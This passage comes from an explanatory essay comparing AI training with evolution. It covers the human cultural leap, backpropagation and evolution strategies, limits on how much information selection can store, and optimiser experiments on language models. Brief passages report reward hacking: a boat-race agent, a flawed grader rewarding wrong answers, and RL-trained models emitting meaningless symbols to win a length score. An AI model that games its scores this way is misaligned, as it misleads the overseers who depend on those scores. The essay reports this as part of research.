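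Pope sees no comparable waste in AI training. Developers put most of their computing power into one large run and keep the result in the parameters, rather than spreading it over millions of tiny networks that they then delete. They train each new model from scratch, but each leading model uses several times as much computing power as the one before. If the factor were ten, reusing all the computation from every earlier model would add only about 11% to the newest one's (1/10 + 1/100 + 1/1,000 and so on).

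Pope still thinks that AI could progress very fast, in either of two ways. AI systems could do AI research, and progress would speed up sharply around the time they contribute more than people do. They could also seek out their own training data. A system that needed to improve at bioengineering, for example, might gather and analyse biological data much faster than human scientists can. He expects either process to be less abrupt than the human leap, because neither would suddenly introduce a form of learning many thousands of times faster than anything before it. Developers can also experiment with early versions of both.

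Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thought that these processes closely paralleled human culture and that Pope was underrating them. People who improve how they teach their children are doing much the same thing as AI systems that find better training data for other AI systems. If an AI could do the work of a human researcher, developers could run many fast copies of it, and he saw no reason why research would not then speed up by orders of magnitude. He thought a rise to superintelligence over a few years would still count as sharp, since agricultural civilisation had taken millennia to develop and industrial civilisation had taken centuries.

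Mowshowitz also rejected the claim that evolution provides no evidence at all. He argued that if civilisation had developed slowly and steadily over millions of years, everybody would take that as a reason to expect gradual progress in AI, so the leap that did occur must be at least slight evidence against it.

Pope and Mowshowitz differ over how likely the human leap was if learning systems in general have no tendency to make sudden leaps. Pope replied to Mowshowitz that it was almost certain anyway, because of all the learning that death had been wiping out. Suppose someone gives the general tendency a 20% probability, and that a human leap was almost certain if the tendency exists. If Pope is right, the leap fits both possibilities equally well, and the probability stays at 20%. But if the chance of a human leap without the tendency was only one half, the probability rises to 33%, which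 is 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5). Mowshowitz accepted that if the leap really was inevitable, people should argue about its causes instead of citing it as a precedent. How much the leap counts as evidence therefore depends on how sure anyone can be of Pope's account of human history.

Jan Kulveit, another AI researcher, thinks that nobody can be very sure of it. In *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* (2023), he points out that animals had many ways to pass things on without genes long before humans appeared. Young animals imitate their parents, and beavers inherit dams. In some regions of a monkey's brain, about 10% of the neurons respond both when the monkey performs a hand movement and when it sees another animal perform the same one. Kulveit regards these "mirror neurons" as a high-capacity channel for imitation. He finds it suspicious that monkeys gained so little from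 this channel if any species that could transmit learning stood to benefit so much.

Kulveit suggests that something else may have been missing. Culture might be a second process of evolution, in which ideas and practices spread from brain to brain and the successful ones survive. Once this process began, it could lead to the discovery of fire, language and trade. He imagines a world in which an ancestor needs to repeat one exact string of 128 bits to gain a large advantage. The ancestors have plenty of capacity to pass the string on, but none of them has found it yet. The leap in such a world would be very abrupt, and nobody could predict it from a record of how well the ancestors transmitted information.

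The mirror neurons Kulveit cites are weaker evidence than he implies, since a neuron that fires when a monkey sees an action does not prove that the monkey can copy it. One commenter objected that without language, animals have no channel that can carry general knowledge about the world. Kulveit replied that this helped his case, because language is the sort of invention that could arrive suddenly and make many others possible. He is sceptical of all strong conclusions from human evolution, including those about sudden change, and does not conclude that AI will make a leap.

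The timing of the human leap weakens the original argument whichever of them is right. *Homo sapiens* appeared about 300,000 years ago, spread out of Africa about 55,000 years ago, took up farming about 12,000 years ago and began to write about 6,000 years ago. For most of that time people were hunter-gatherers whose tools improved only gradually. So most of the gap between chimpanzees and modern humans also separates modern humans from early *Homo sapiens*, whose brains were about the same size. The brain's internal organisation may have kept improving after its size settled, which skulls would not show. Even so, the vast gain required a very long accumulation of knowledge as well as a modest change in the brain, and a language model has had much of that knowledge to learn from since the first step of pretraining.

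To weaken the ape argument, Pope's explanation only has to account for a large part of the leap, and it probably does. But his conclusion that evolution provides no evidence at all requires more certainty about human prehistory than anyone has.

### Which part of AI training corresponds to a lifetime?

When Pope says that AI training has no counterpart to the loss at death, he treats training as the equivalent of learning within a lifetime. A brain adjusts its connections in response to experience, and gradient descent adjusts parameters in response to data. The counterpart of evolution is then the developers' choice of architecture and settings. The size of the human genome supports this comparison. It has about three billion letters, far too few to specify the trillions of connections in an adult brain, so experience must determine most of them.

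Jacob Buckman's *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* compares gradient descent with evolution instead. He argues that the counterpart of human learning is in-context learning, in which a model picks something up from its prompt and uses it for the rest of the conversation while its parameters stay fixed. Training takes several orders of magnitude more text than any person will ever read, and training a model in one skill can ruin its performance at another. In context, however, a model can pick up a new task from an explanation or a few examples, as people can. Buckman acknowledges that his comparison is imperfect, because large models have more parameters than human DNA has letters and can already do far more at the start of a conversation than a newborn baby can.

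| | Pope's comparison | Buckman's comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Counterpart of evolution | Developers' choice of architecture and settings | Gradient descent |
| Counterpart of learning in a lifetime | Gradient descent | Learning from the prompt |
| What is lost at the end | Very little, because developers save the parameters | Whatever the model learned during the conversation |

Researchers have found it useful to compare neural network training both to evolution and to learning within a lifetime, though either comparison can help with one question and mislead on another. Ku, Griffiths and Chan, in work from Google DeepMind and Princeton presented at a 2026 conference, liken changes in a model's parameters to genetic evolution, and learning from the prompt to an animal's flexibility during its life. Biologists expect genes to adapt to stable features of the environment, and flexibility to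 help when conditions change and animals have reliable cues. Ku, Griffiths and Chan tested whether the same factors determine which kind of learning a model relies on. *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks* (Russin, Pavlick and Frank, 2025) instead compares the same two processes in a model to two ways people learn within a lifetime, slowly by trial and error or quickly by inferring a rule.

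An older essay, *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, questions whether people will create artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI with abilities as broad as a person's, by running an automatic search such as gradient descent. In the picture it criticises, the search discovers the algorithm that does the thinking, as evolution discovered the human brain. Anyone who expects people to write more of that algorithm themselves has less reason to accept either column of the table.

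Whether AI has a bottleneck like the one Pope describes depends on the choice of comparison. Kulveit suggests explaining something new to GPT-4, then opening a new chat to check whether the model has retained it, which it has not. On Buckman's comparison, this corresponds to the loss of learning at death, and the equivalent of human culture would be a method for keeping what models learn while people use them.

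The size of the loss still matters, and Pope's reasoning about it holds up better. Death erased far more learning than natural selection preserved. A conversation contains perhaps a few thousand words, while a large model is pretrained on trillions, so saving one conversation would add almost nothing. Saving the lessons of every conversation might add a great deal, especially if companies used much more computing power to run models than to train them. Some of those lessons already reach new models, because developers can train them on text that earlier models produced, much as young apes learn a little from their mothers.

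Ape species lost almost everything their members learned, and no ape could have noticed. AI researchers have noticed a similar loss in their own systems, and some are trying to give models lasting memory. If they succeed and progress then leaps ahead, the size of the leap may surprise them, but they will have been trying to build the ability that caused it.

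## How does gradient descent differ from mutation and selection?

Gradient descent calculates which way to move each parameter before it moves any of them, and mutation has no equivalent step. For a large network, gradient descent therefore needs far less computation to make each improvement.

### One step of gradient descent

Let *θ* stand for the full list of parameters and *L*(*θ*) for the loss. The gradient, ∇*L*(*θ*), is a list of the same length. For each parameter, it gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter alone increased slightly. One step of gradient descent is

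*θ*(new) = *θ* − *η* ∇*L*(*θ*)

where *η*, the learning rate, is a small number that developers choose. The minus sign moves each parameter in the direction that lowers the loss, and parameters with larger effects move further.

Developers could find the gradient by nudging each parameter in turn, rerunning the network and seeing how the loss changes, but a network with a million parameters would need a million extra runs for every step. Backpropagation computes the same gradient with one pass forwards through the network and one pass backwards. It is a method of credit assignment, which means working out how much each part of a system contributed to a good or bad result.

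Consider a network with only two parameters, *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 3. It multiplies its input by *a* and then multiplies the result by *b*. An input of 2 gives an intermediate value of 1 and an output of 3. If the correct answer is 5 and the loss is the squared error, the loss is (3 − 5)² = 4. The backward pass starts from there:

1. A small increase in the output changes the loss at a rate of 2 × (3 − 5) = −4.
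2. The output is *b* times the intermediate value, which is 1, so the rate for *b* is −4 × 1 = −4.
3. The network multiplies the intermediate value by *b*, which is 3, so the rate for the intermediate value is −4 × 3 = −12.
4. The intermediate value is *a* times the input, which is 2, so the rate for *a* is −12 × 2 = −24.

Each line multiplies a rate from an earlier line by the effect of one more link in the chain, which is the chain rule of calculus. Both parameters have negative rates, so increasing either would lower the loss, and *a* has six times the effect of *b*. With a learning rate of 0.001, *a* becomes 0.524, *b* becomes 3.004, and the loss falls from 4 to about 3.43.

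Backpropagation needs little computation because parameters share most of the calculation. If a thousand parameters fed into the intermediate value, the software would work out the −12 once and use it for all of them. The forward pass does one multiplication for each parameter, and the backward pass does at most two, one for the parameter's own rate and one to carry the calculation further back. The two passes together therefore take about as much computation as three runs of the model, however many parameters it has.

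*Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations* (2024) calls this the cheap gradient principle and traces it to an observation by Phil Wolfe. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) says the full gradient takes two to three times as much computation as running the function once, and always less than six times as much, while *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) says four or five times. The method also uses a lot of memory because the software has to store the intermediate values until the backward pass is over, as *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) explains.

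### One round of mutation and selection

A program that imitates mutation adds a random number to every parameter:

*θ*(mutant) = *θ* + *σε*

Here *ε* is a list of random numbers from a normal distribution, one for each parameter, and *σ* sets the size of the mutation. The program runs the mutated network and keeps it if the loss is lower, or makes many mutants and keeps the best. Each trial produces a single score for a million changes made at once. About half of those changes may have helped and half done harm, but the score measures only their combined effect.

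Evolution strategies make better use of the same trials. Salimans and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, describe a loop in which a program mutates a population of parameter lists, scores each one and combines the results. *A Scalable Finite Difference Method for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) writes the combination as

*ĝ* = (1/*σN*) Σ *R*(*θ* + *σεᵢ*) *εᵢ*

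where *N* is the number of mutants and *R* is the score. Mutations that scored well pull the average towards themselves. If the program first subtracts the score of the unmutated network, mutations that did harm count negatively, so they contribute information too. A change that raises the loss shows that the opposite change would probably lower it.

The result is an estimate of the gradient. Selection among very many tiny mutations can also follow the gradient on average, which is the idea behind the equivalence Elmore cites. Evolution strategies have two practical advantages as well. They need no backward pass, and many computers can share the work by exchanging only their scores and the short codes, called seeds, that generate the random numbers.

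### An example with a million parameters

Suppose that a network has *d* = 1,000,000 parameters and that every method takes a step of the same small length *r*, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Suppose also that the loss is locally linear, meaning that the effects of small changes simply add up. A step then lowers the loss by

*r* ‖∇*L*‖ cos *φ*

where ‖∇*L*‖ is the length of the gradient and *φ* is the angle between the step and the steepest way down. A gradient step has an angle of zero and a cosine of 1, so the cosine of any other step is its gain as a fraction of the gradient step's gain.

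The cosine of a random direction averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√*d*, or 0.001 in this case. Half of all random changes therefore make the network worse, and a typical helpful one gains about 0.1% of what the gradient step gains. The best of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of 1,000 mutations gains

3.24 / √1,000,000 ≈ 0.0032, or about 0.3%.

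For the weighted average, the question is how much noise surrounds the true gradient. *On the Optimal Construction of Unbiased Gradient Estimators for Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2025) shows that an estimate from one random direction has a variance of (*d* − 1)‖∇*L*‖². Averaging *N* independent estimates divides the variance by *N*. Almost all of this noise is at right angles to the gradient, so by Pythagoras's theorem the cosine is about

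1 / √(1 + (*d* − 1)/*N*) ≈ 1 / √1,001 ≈ 0.032, or about 3%.

| Method | Runs of the model | Gain compared with a gradient step, 1 million parameters | The same, 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient step | About 3 | 100% | 100% |
| Best of 1,000 random changes | 1,000 | 0.32% | 0.01% |
| Average of 1,000 random changes, weighted by score | 1,000 | 3.2% | 0.1% |

Gradient descent could take about 333 steps with the compute used for 1,000 runs. Per run, it is therefore about 10,000 times as efficient as the weighted average and 100,000 times as efficient as picking the best mutant. If computing the gradient took as much compute as five runs instead of three, these ratios would fall by only 40%.

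Adding trials helps the weighted average far more than it helps picking the best mutant. With 1,000 mutants, the average achieves 3% of the gain of a gradient step, and with about 333,000 it would achieve half. Picking the best mutant would take more than 10²⁰⁰ tries to reach even that 3%. But *An Educated Guess* (2026) points out that even for the average, the number of trials has to grow with the number of parameters to keep the error the same.

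*An Educated Guess* also describes a compromise. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million parameters. A program can nudge the 1,000 outputs instead of mutating the parameters, estimate their effects on the loss, and use one step of the chain rule to work out what each parameter contributed. For a single training example, using this knowledge of how the parts connect divides the variance by 1,000, so far fewer trials are needed. By the formula above, 1,000 trials would gain about 71% of what the gradient step gains.

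The example simplifies both processes. Real loss functions are curved, and a living population tests its variants in parallel rather than one at a time. Sexual reproduction also combines useful mutations from different parents, which the best-of-1,000 method does not do.

### How much selection can write into a genome

Biologists have studied the limits of selection by measuring it in bits, where one bit rules out half of the possibilities. Yudkowsky's essay *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* gives the example of two parents with 16 children. If the population stays the same size, only two of the children will breed. Going from 16 to 2 means halving three times, so selection can supply at most three bits per generation. It usually supplies less, because many deaths are due to bad luck and selection also has to remove harmful new mutations.

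Kimura (1961), in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, showed that the rate at which information builds up is proportional to the fitness a population loses while better genes replace worse ones. He estimated that animals had gained about 100 million bits (12.5 megabytes) in the 500 million years since the start of the Cambrian period. The physicist David MacKay later summarised Kimura's limit as one bit per generation for a population that doubles each generation before selection halves it again.

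MacKay's own model, from 1999, gave a very different result for sexual populations. Each genome is a string of *G* bits, each either good or bad, and its fitness is the number of good bits. The population gains roughly one bit per generation without sex, but an amount proportional to √*G* with it. If *G* is 100 million, random genomes have 50 million good bits on average, with a standard deviation of 5,000. Removing the less fit half raises the average by about 4,000. The survivors' children inherit new mixtures of their parents' genes, which restores much of the variation, so selection can raise the average nearly as much in the next generation. Without sex, copies of the fittest genome soon take over, and further progress depends on new mutations. *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011) repeats this comparison as an established result.

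Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, calls it absurd to assume, as MacKay does, that the benefits of good genes simply add up, because one broken enzyme can stop a whole chain of chemical reactions that a cell needs. Worden also prefers to count information in an animal's observable traits instead of its DNA. For example, a species in which everyone has blue eyes has one more bit than a species split evenly between blue and brown. He argues that this information grows by at most about log₂(*N*/2) bits per generation when each pair has *N* offspring, or three bits for 16 offspring.

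*Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022) proves a more general limit that does not depend on MacKay's model of fitness. It shows that the early limits were too strict because they ignored chance. Weak selection on many genes at once uses far less variation in fitness per bit gained than strong selection on one gene, and can raise the limit by a factor equal to the population size. In a hypothetical case with an effective population of 10,000, selection could store 600 bits per generation, or 600 million bits in a million generations. Hledík and colleagues think it unlikely that this ever happened, since some selection was probably strong and some of it later reversed.

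Estimates of the limit range from about one bit per generation to several thousand. Biologists have not agreed on a measure, and Peck (2025) proposed another in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*

### The genome bottleneck

In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that natural selection could give our ancestors only "a handful" of bits per generation, and that gradient descent can learn much more from a thousand batches of text than selection adds to genes in a thousand generations. Work by Hledík and colleagues suggests that "a handful" may be too low as a hard limit, but the comparison probably still holds. A loss of 2.30, as in the cat and mat example, equals 3.3 bits per word, so a batch of a million words at that loss contains up to 3.3 million bits that the model did not predict. Much of this is specific to the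 passages in the batch, but a model that retained even 1% would gain about 33,000 bits from one step.

Natural selection also has to work through a genome, whereas gradient descent changes the network's parameters directly. A human genome can hold about 750 megabytes, far too little to list the connections in a brain, and much of its sequence is repetitive. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, more than 1,000 times the capacity of the genome.

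Yudkowsky and Soares think the genetic bottleneck affects what kind of mind results. Early humans benefited from looking like trustworthy friends. A few genes could not encode a complete guide to deception, so selection favoured a simpler solution, which was people who really did care about their friends. Gradient descent can encode huge numbers of separate conversational patterns, so it relies less on such a shortcut. This account of human friendship is plausible but untested, though it illustrates why training on human behaviour need not reproduce the motives behind it.

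The genetic bottleneck may also have had advantages, because a genetic change can alter how an entire brain develops, whereas gradient descent adjusts the parameters of a fixed architecture. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and can perform at most about 500 operations in sequence for each piece of a word it produces. Yudkowsky and Soares's "wild guess" is that models of that period relied on a vast collection of fairly shallow patterns, though they add that the models of 2025 already seemed less shallow.

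### What the gradient leaves out

A gradient contains information only about the measured loss. In the boat race that Clark describes, the researchers wanted the boat to finish, but the gradients carried no information about that goal. If a mistake in the grader rewards a wrong answer, backpropagation will accurately compute how to make that answer more likely.

The gradient's information is also valid only close to the current parameters. In the network with two parameters, the loss change calculated from the gradient for a learning rate of 0.001 was a drop of 0.59, and the loss fell by 0.57. With a learning rate of 0.1, the parameters would become *a* = 2.9 and *b* = 3.4, the output would rise to 19.72, and the loss would rise from 4 to about 217. Training therefore takes small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one.

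The gradient can also miss changes that work only in combination, because each rate describes the effect of changing one parameter while the others stay fixed. Suppose that *a* and *b* both start at zero. The output is zero and stays zero if only one of them changes, so both rates are zero and gradient descent does nothing, even though raising both together would lower the loss. Developers avoid this case by starting from random values, but the underlying difficulty resembles one in Lenski's experiment. Selection for citrate use could not favour the preparatory mutations until the final one occurred, so they had to spread by chance or for some other reason.

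A gradient is a list of numbers, one for each parameter, and none of them is labeled with an ability such as "arithmetic" or "flattery". A step that makes a model better at predicting chemistry textbooks may also make it slightly better at planning a synthesis, and the calculation represents both as the same fall in loss. Gradient descent is far more efficient than mutation and selection, but this efficiency does not let developers predict what their model will be able to do.

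### When one score covers a long attempt

In pretraining, the model receives a correction for every word it predicts. Reinforcement learning often provides much less information. A coding model may take hundreds of actions to repair a program before an automatic grader runs the tests and reports a pass or a fail. That result carries at most one bit of information, and about 0.08 bits on average if the model succeeds 1% of the time.

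The grader is usually an ordinary program outside the network, so backpropagation cannot trace the score back through it. A common solution is to let the model make several attempts and compare each score with the average. Training then makes every action in an above-average attempt more likely and every action in a below-average attempt less likely. Backpropagation still calculates exactly how each parameter affects the probability of each action, but it cannot determine which actions helped. If the model spent 50 actions on a wrong theory before it found the fault, a passing score makes those 50 actions more likely along with the useful ones.

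Averaging corrects such mistakes, because useless actions turn up in failures as well as successes, but it takes many attempts. Suppose one good decision raises the chance of success from 50% to 60%, and the model makes that decision in 200 of 400 attempts. Chance alone will typically shift the difference between the success rates with and without the decision by about five percentage points, so the true difference of ten points is only just detectable.

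Evolution strategies change a network's parameters once, before each attempt at a task. *Evolution Strategies for Deep RL pretraining* (2026) explains that the noise in their estimate of how to improve the parameters therefore does not depend on how long the attempt lasts, whereas the usual methods add randomness at every action. This makes evolution strategies more competitive when rewards are rare, although their estimates still get worse as the number of parameters grows.

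Natural selection has an even coarser score, since an animal's number of surviving offspring reflects everything it did in its life. Reinforcement learning has an advantage even when its scores are coarse, because a pretrained model's attempts already draw on what it has learned. They are more like the trials of Vincenti's aircraft designers than like mutations. But if every attempt fails, every score equals the average and training changes nothing, no matter how close some attempts came. Developers then have to find an easier version of the task or a grader that rewards partial progress.

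## Do evolutionary methods and gradient descent produce the same networks?

Gradient descent improves a large network with far less computation than mutation and selection, but the two methods could still produce the same networks. If they do, the training method explains little about which abilities networks acquire. Researchers have used mathematics and experiments on games, language models and small networks that draw pictures to look for differences between the results.

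### Small mutations follow the gradient

*Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) analyses a very simple form of artificial evolution. A program mutates every parameter of a single network at once and keeps the mutation if the loss does not rise. If the loss rises by Δ*U*, the program keeps the mutation with probability *e*^(−*β*Δ*U*), so a larger *β* means stricter selection. At infinite *β*, the program rejects every mutation that raises the loss.

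They proved that when mutations are very small and *β* is finite, the parameters change at each attempt by

−(*βσ*²/2) ∇*L* + random noise

where *σ* is the size of the mutations and ∇*L* is the gradient of the loss. The first term is gradient descent with a learning rate of *βσ*²/2. If the program starts many times from the same network and averages the results, the noise cancels and the average follows gradient descent. At infinite *β*, the average step still points straight down the gradient, but its length is always about 0.4*σ*, however steep the slope.

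To test this, they trained a network with 7,489 parameters to reproduce a sine wave, once by gradient descent and 100 times by mutation with infinite *β*. The average of the mutated networks matched the gradient descent network almost exactly, parameter by parameter.

The proof assumes that the loss is almost linear over the range of a mutation and that the same parameters always give the same loss. Networks with larger mutations still learned, but by a different route, and those with very large mutations did not learn. The proof also does not cover populations that exchange information or mutations that change a network's structure. Elmore's claim that training and natural selection are basically the same process therefore holds for an idealised kind of mutation. It does not cover the copying error that let Lenski's bacteria feed on citrate, because that error rearranged DNA instead of slightly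 adjusting a number.

Evolutionary search and gradient descent can follow the same path but need different amounts of computation. The equations imply that at infinite *β*, an average attempt moves the sine-wave network 0.4*σ* down the slope and about 61*σ* in random directions. Downhill movement grows in proportion to the number of attempts, while random movement grows with its square root. On a constant slope, the downhill movement therefore equals the random movement after about 23,500 attempts, or π times the network's 7,489 parameters. A network with a billion parameters would need about three billion attempts, each requiring a run of the model.

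### Games and simulated robots

In 2017, Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether evolution strategies could compete with reinforcement learning. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* compares them with A3C, a reinforcement learning method that uses backpropagation, on 51 Atari games. Evolution strategies did better on 23 games and worse on 28. They generally needed 3 to 10 times as much play to match A3C's final scores. In the main comparison, they used a billion frames of play to A3C's 320 million, but the computation was about equal because evolution strategies need no backward pass and no separate estimate of future scores.

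The method's main attraction was speed. A simulated humanoid took about 11 hours to learn to walk on one machine with 18 processor cores, but 10 minutes on 1,440 cores.

Evolution strategies and A3C had close overall results on Atari, but their scores on some games differed widely. Evolution strategies averaged 9.5 points at Breakout, where A3C scored 551.6, but they scored 760 at Venture, where A3C scored 19. Some of the simulated humanoids trained with evolution strategies learned to walk sideways or backwards, which the researchers never saw with the reinforcement learning method they used for comparison.

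These differences probably arise because reinforcement learning explores by varying a network's actions, while evolution strategies vary its parameters. In some Atari games, the mutated networks at first tended to repeat one action whatever was on the screen, so they seldom scored points to learn from. The researchers largely solved this by changing how the network rescales its internal signals. When rewards are rare, the optimiser and the architecture together can determine whether a network learns an ability at all.

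### Language models with billions of parameters

For years, researchers applied evolution strategies only to networks with up to a few million parameters, since larger ones seemed to need too many trials. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used these methods to fine-tune pretrained language models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, which means they trained the models further on particular tasks. They made only 30 mutants per step.

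The task was to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target, such as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 = 950. Across seven models, evolution strategies raised accuracy by an average of 36.4 percentage points, compared with 21.4 for the best reinforcement learning setting. Evolution strategies raised the smallest model's accuracy from 0.1% to 14.4%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 0.5%. Every method had the same number of training evaluations. The researchers tuned reinforcement learning separately for each model but used the same evolution strategies settings for all of them.

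In another experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained a model to give short answers and scored it only on length. Models trained with reinforcement learning sometimes answered with a few meaningless symbols, which scored well, unless the researchers added a penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour. Models trained with evolution strategies did not do this, even without the penalty. The researchers suggest that evolution strategies favour parameter settings where nearby settings also score well, so a trick that works only at one precise setting adds little to the score. If they are right, the choice of optimiser affected which of several high-scoring behaviours the model learned.

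*Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) made much larger populations practical with a method called EGGROLL. Mutating a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs ordinarily takes a million random numbers, but EGGROLL can do it with two lists of 1,000. With large populations, it trained billion-parameter models about a hundred times as fast as ordinary evolution strategies. On the same arithmetic task, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with EGGROLL scored 35%, compared with 23% when trained with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, using the same hardware and time. That model's unusual architecture suits large populations, and on more conventional language models the two methods performed about equally well.

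Sarkar and colleagues also proved that the average update from evolution strategies approaches the gradient as the number of parameters *d* grows, if the mutation size shrinks faster than 1/√*d*. This is a counterpart to the result of Whitelam and colleagues.

Pretraining was much harder. They trained a very small language model from scratch with up to 1,048,576 mutants per step. It reached a loss of 3.40 bits per character, while a population of two did far worse. A network of similar dimensions, trained by gradient descent on the same amount of data per step, reached 3.58. But the evolved network used about 180 times as much processor time, and the two networks had different architectures, so its lower loss is weak evidence that evolution is the better optimiser.

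### Why 30 mutants can be enough

Earlier experiments used many more mutants for much smaller networks. Qiu and colleagues say the 2017 work used a population of 10,000, while Sarkar and colleagues say it used no more than 1,440. By the arithmetic in the previous section, 30 mutants should give a gradient estimate that is far too noisy to be useful for billions of parameters.

*The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (2026) reports that fine-tuning moves a model about 15,000 units in irrelevant directions for every unit of useful movement. The earlier formula gives nearly the same ratio of noise to useful movement for 7 billion parameters and 30 mutants, since √(7,000,000,000/30) ≈ 15,300.

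But that section compared steps of equal length, and evolution strategies can take longer ones. If the irrelevant movement does no harm, a step 15,000 times as long makes as much progress as the gradient step. Even a short irrelevant move raises the loss where it is sharply curved, but the model can drift a long way without getting worse where the loss is nearly flat. According to *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, the improvement from each step stops growing at a population of around 30 because by then the noise is too small for curvature to matter.

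The number of parameters can therefore greatly overstate how hard a problem is. Salimans and colleagues give the example of a model that receives a second copy of every input, with a new parameter for each copy. It has twice as many parameters, but the problem is no harder. If only 1,000 independent directions out of 7 billion affect the score, then 1,000 replaces 7 billion in the formula, and 30 mutants achieve about 17% of the gain of a gradient step of the same length in those directions.

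Qiu and colleagues suspect that pretrained models have few important directions of this kind. That would fit both their finding that 30 mutants were enough for fine-tuning and Sarkar and colleagues' finding that pretraining needed large populations. Gradient descent has already done most of the training before fine-tuning begins, so the fine-tuning experiments do not show that evolution strategies could have produced the models from scratch.

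Even 30 mutants may be more than necessary. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cho and Han, 2026) reports improving models with up to 7 billion parameters using only two. With pass-or-fail scoring, two mutants often tie, and then the step provides no information. Cho and Han attribute much of the apparent need for larger populations to how researchers score the mutants and rescale those scores, though they do not claim that two are always enough.

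Directions in parameter space that don't affect arithmetic may affect other abilities. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, found that evolution strategies and GRPO can reach similar accuracy while moving very differently through parameter space. Abdi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, report that models fine-tuned with evolution strategies lose earlier abilities, and that the updates are larger and change more parameters than GRPO's.

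The evidence for forgetting is thin. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that it comes from one model, one training task and one test of other abilities, with little training data. In the experiment on short answers, Qiu and colleagues found that evolution strategies changed the model's behaviour less than reinforcement learning did at a similar score. It is still unclear whether the optimiser affects abilities outside the training task.

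### Guess-and-check training

Guess-and-check training is a more radical test of the optimiser's importance because it doesn't use one. A program fills a network with random parameters, checks whether the network fits the training examples, and starts again if it does not. The program never improves a guess, so the path of the search cannot explain what the network learns.

In 2023, Chiang and colleagues tested random networks. According to *Neural Redshift* (2024), those that fit the training data well also did well on new data. That would be surprising if all possible rules were equally common among random networks. If the task were to label pictures as cats or dogs, half of the possible rules that label the first 20 pictures correctly would label the twenty-first "cat", so a rule chosen at random from them would be right only half the time. The networks can do better only if simple rules,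 which tend to carry over to new cases, are much more common among random networks than complicated ones.

*Neural Redshift* attributes this bias to how the architecture turns parameters into behaviour. The result held when the loss function was changed, but not when the architecture was replaced with one designed to have no bias towards simple rules. Some networks that fit the training data are bad solutions, but random sampling seldom finds them. Chris Mingard and colleagues have similarly argued that gradient descent mostly finds the rules that random sampling would be most likely to find anyway, so the shape of the parameter space matters more than the optimiser.

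Guess-and-check is practical only for very small tasks. If every labelling were equally likely, fitting 20 examples with two possible labels would take about a million guesses, and fitting 50 would take about 10¹⁵. The experiments are therefore evidence about how simple networks generalise, but much weaker evidence that gradient descent and random sampling would give a large language model the same abilities, since nobody could find such a model by guessing.

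### Two networks that draw the same skull

Two networks can also produce the same outputs and still work differently inside. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with networks from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. Each network takes a pixel's position and returns its colour, so running it on every pixel draws one picture. Visitors saw 15 pictures at a time and picked the ones they liked as parents. The software then mutated the parents' networks and occasionally added neurons. Visitors had no fixed target, so someone breeding pictures of eggs might switch to teapots when one appeared.

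One line of descent led to a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues used gradient descent to train a network with the same architecture, starting from random parameters, to draw that skull. The two pictures were practically identical. They then displayed each neuron's activity as a picture. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appeared early, and separate neurons handled features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, symmetry appeared only in the final layer, after a patchwork of unrelated patterns. Changing a single parameter could make the bred skull wink, but only distorted the trained one. Two other Picbreeder pictures gave similar results.

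The researchers worry that large models contain the same sort of patchwork, with several partial versions of a skill instead of one that works everywhere. GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but failed with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 gets both right, which could mean that it has a single method of counting or that its separate methods cover more cases.

Mutation probably didn't give the bred skull its tidy structure. In an older experiment, Woolley and Stanley set the same evolutionary algorithm to reproduce Picbreeder pictures as fixed targets, without human visitors. The resulting networks had more neurons and connections than the originals, which suggests a similar patchwork. The bred skull's ancestors were symmetrical long before they looked like faces, and later changes built on that symmetry. Gradient descent, by contrast, had the finished skull as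 its target from the first step. Kumar and colleagues expect evolutionary algorithms with a single fixed goal to produce patchworks too, and think gradient descent might avoid them if people used it in a more open-ended way.

The picture networks are also a poor stand-in for language models. Each one learns a single picture and trains on all of it, so it never encounters a new case where having learned symmetry would help. A language model has to predict a vast range of text with a limited number of parameters, so it benefits from using one method in many places. Training a network on thousands of different skulls would be a better test, which the researchers suggest as future work. They also had to rearrange the bred network into regular layers before gradient descent could reproduce the skull, so the architecture may have suited one method better than the other.

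### How far the optimiser could change what abilities appear

With the same architecture, data and scores, changing the optimiser would probably make little difference to a pretrained model's broad abilities, provided both methods could reach a similarly low loss. But if a method needs 180 times as much computation even for a tiny language model, it will in practice fail to produce many abilities that gradient descent can.

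The choice between evolutionary methods and gradient descent matters more when rewards are rare or when several behaviours earn the same score. One method may then find a way of playing a game that the other misses, or learn to write short answers where the other learns to print symbols. A developer could detect some of these differences only by testing the finished model.

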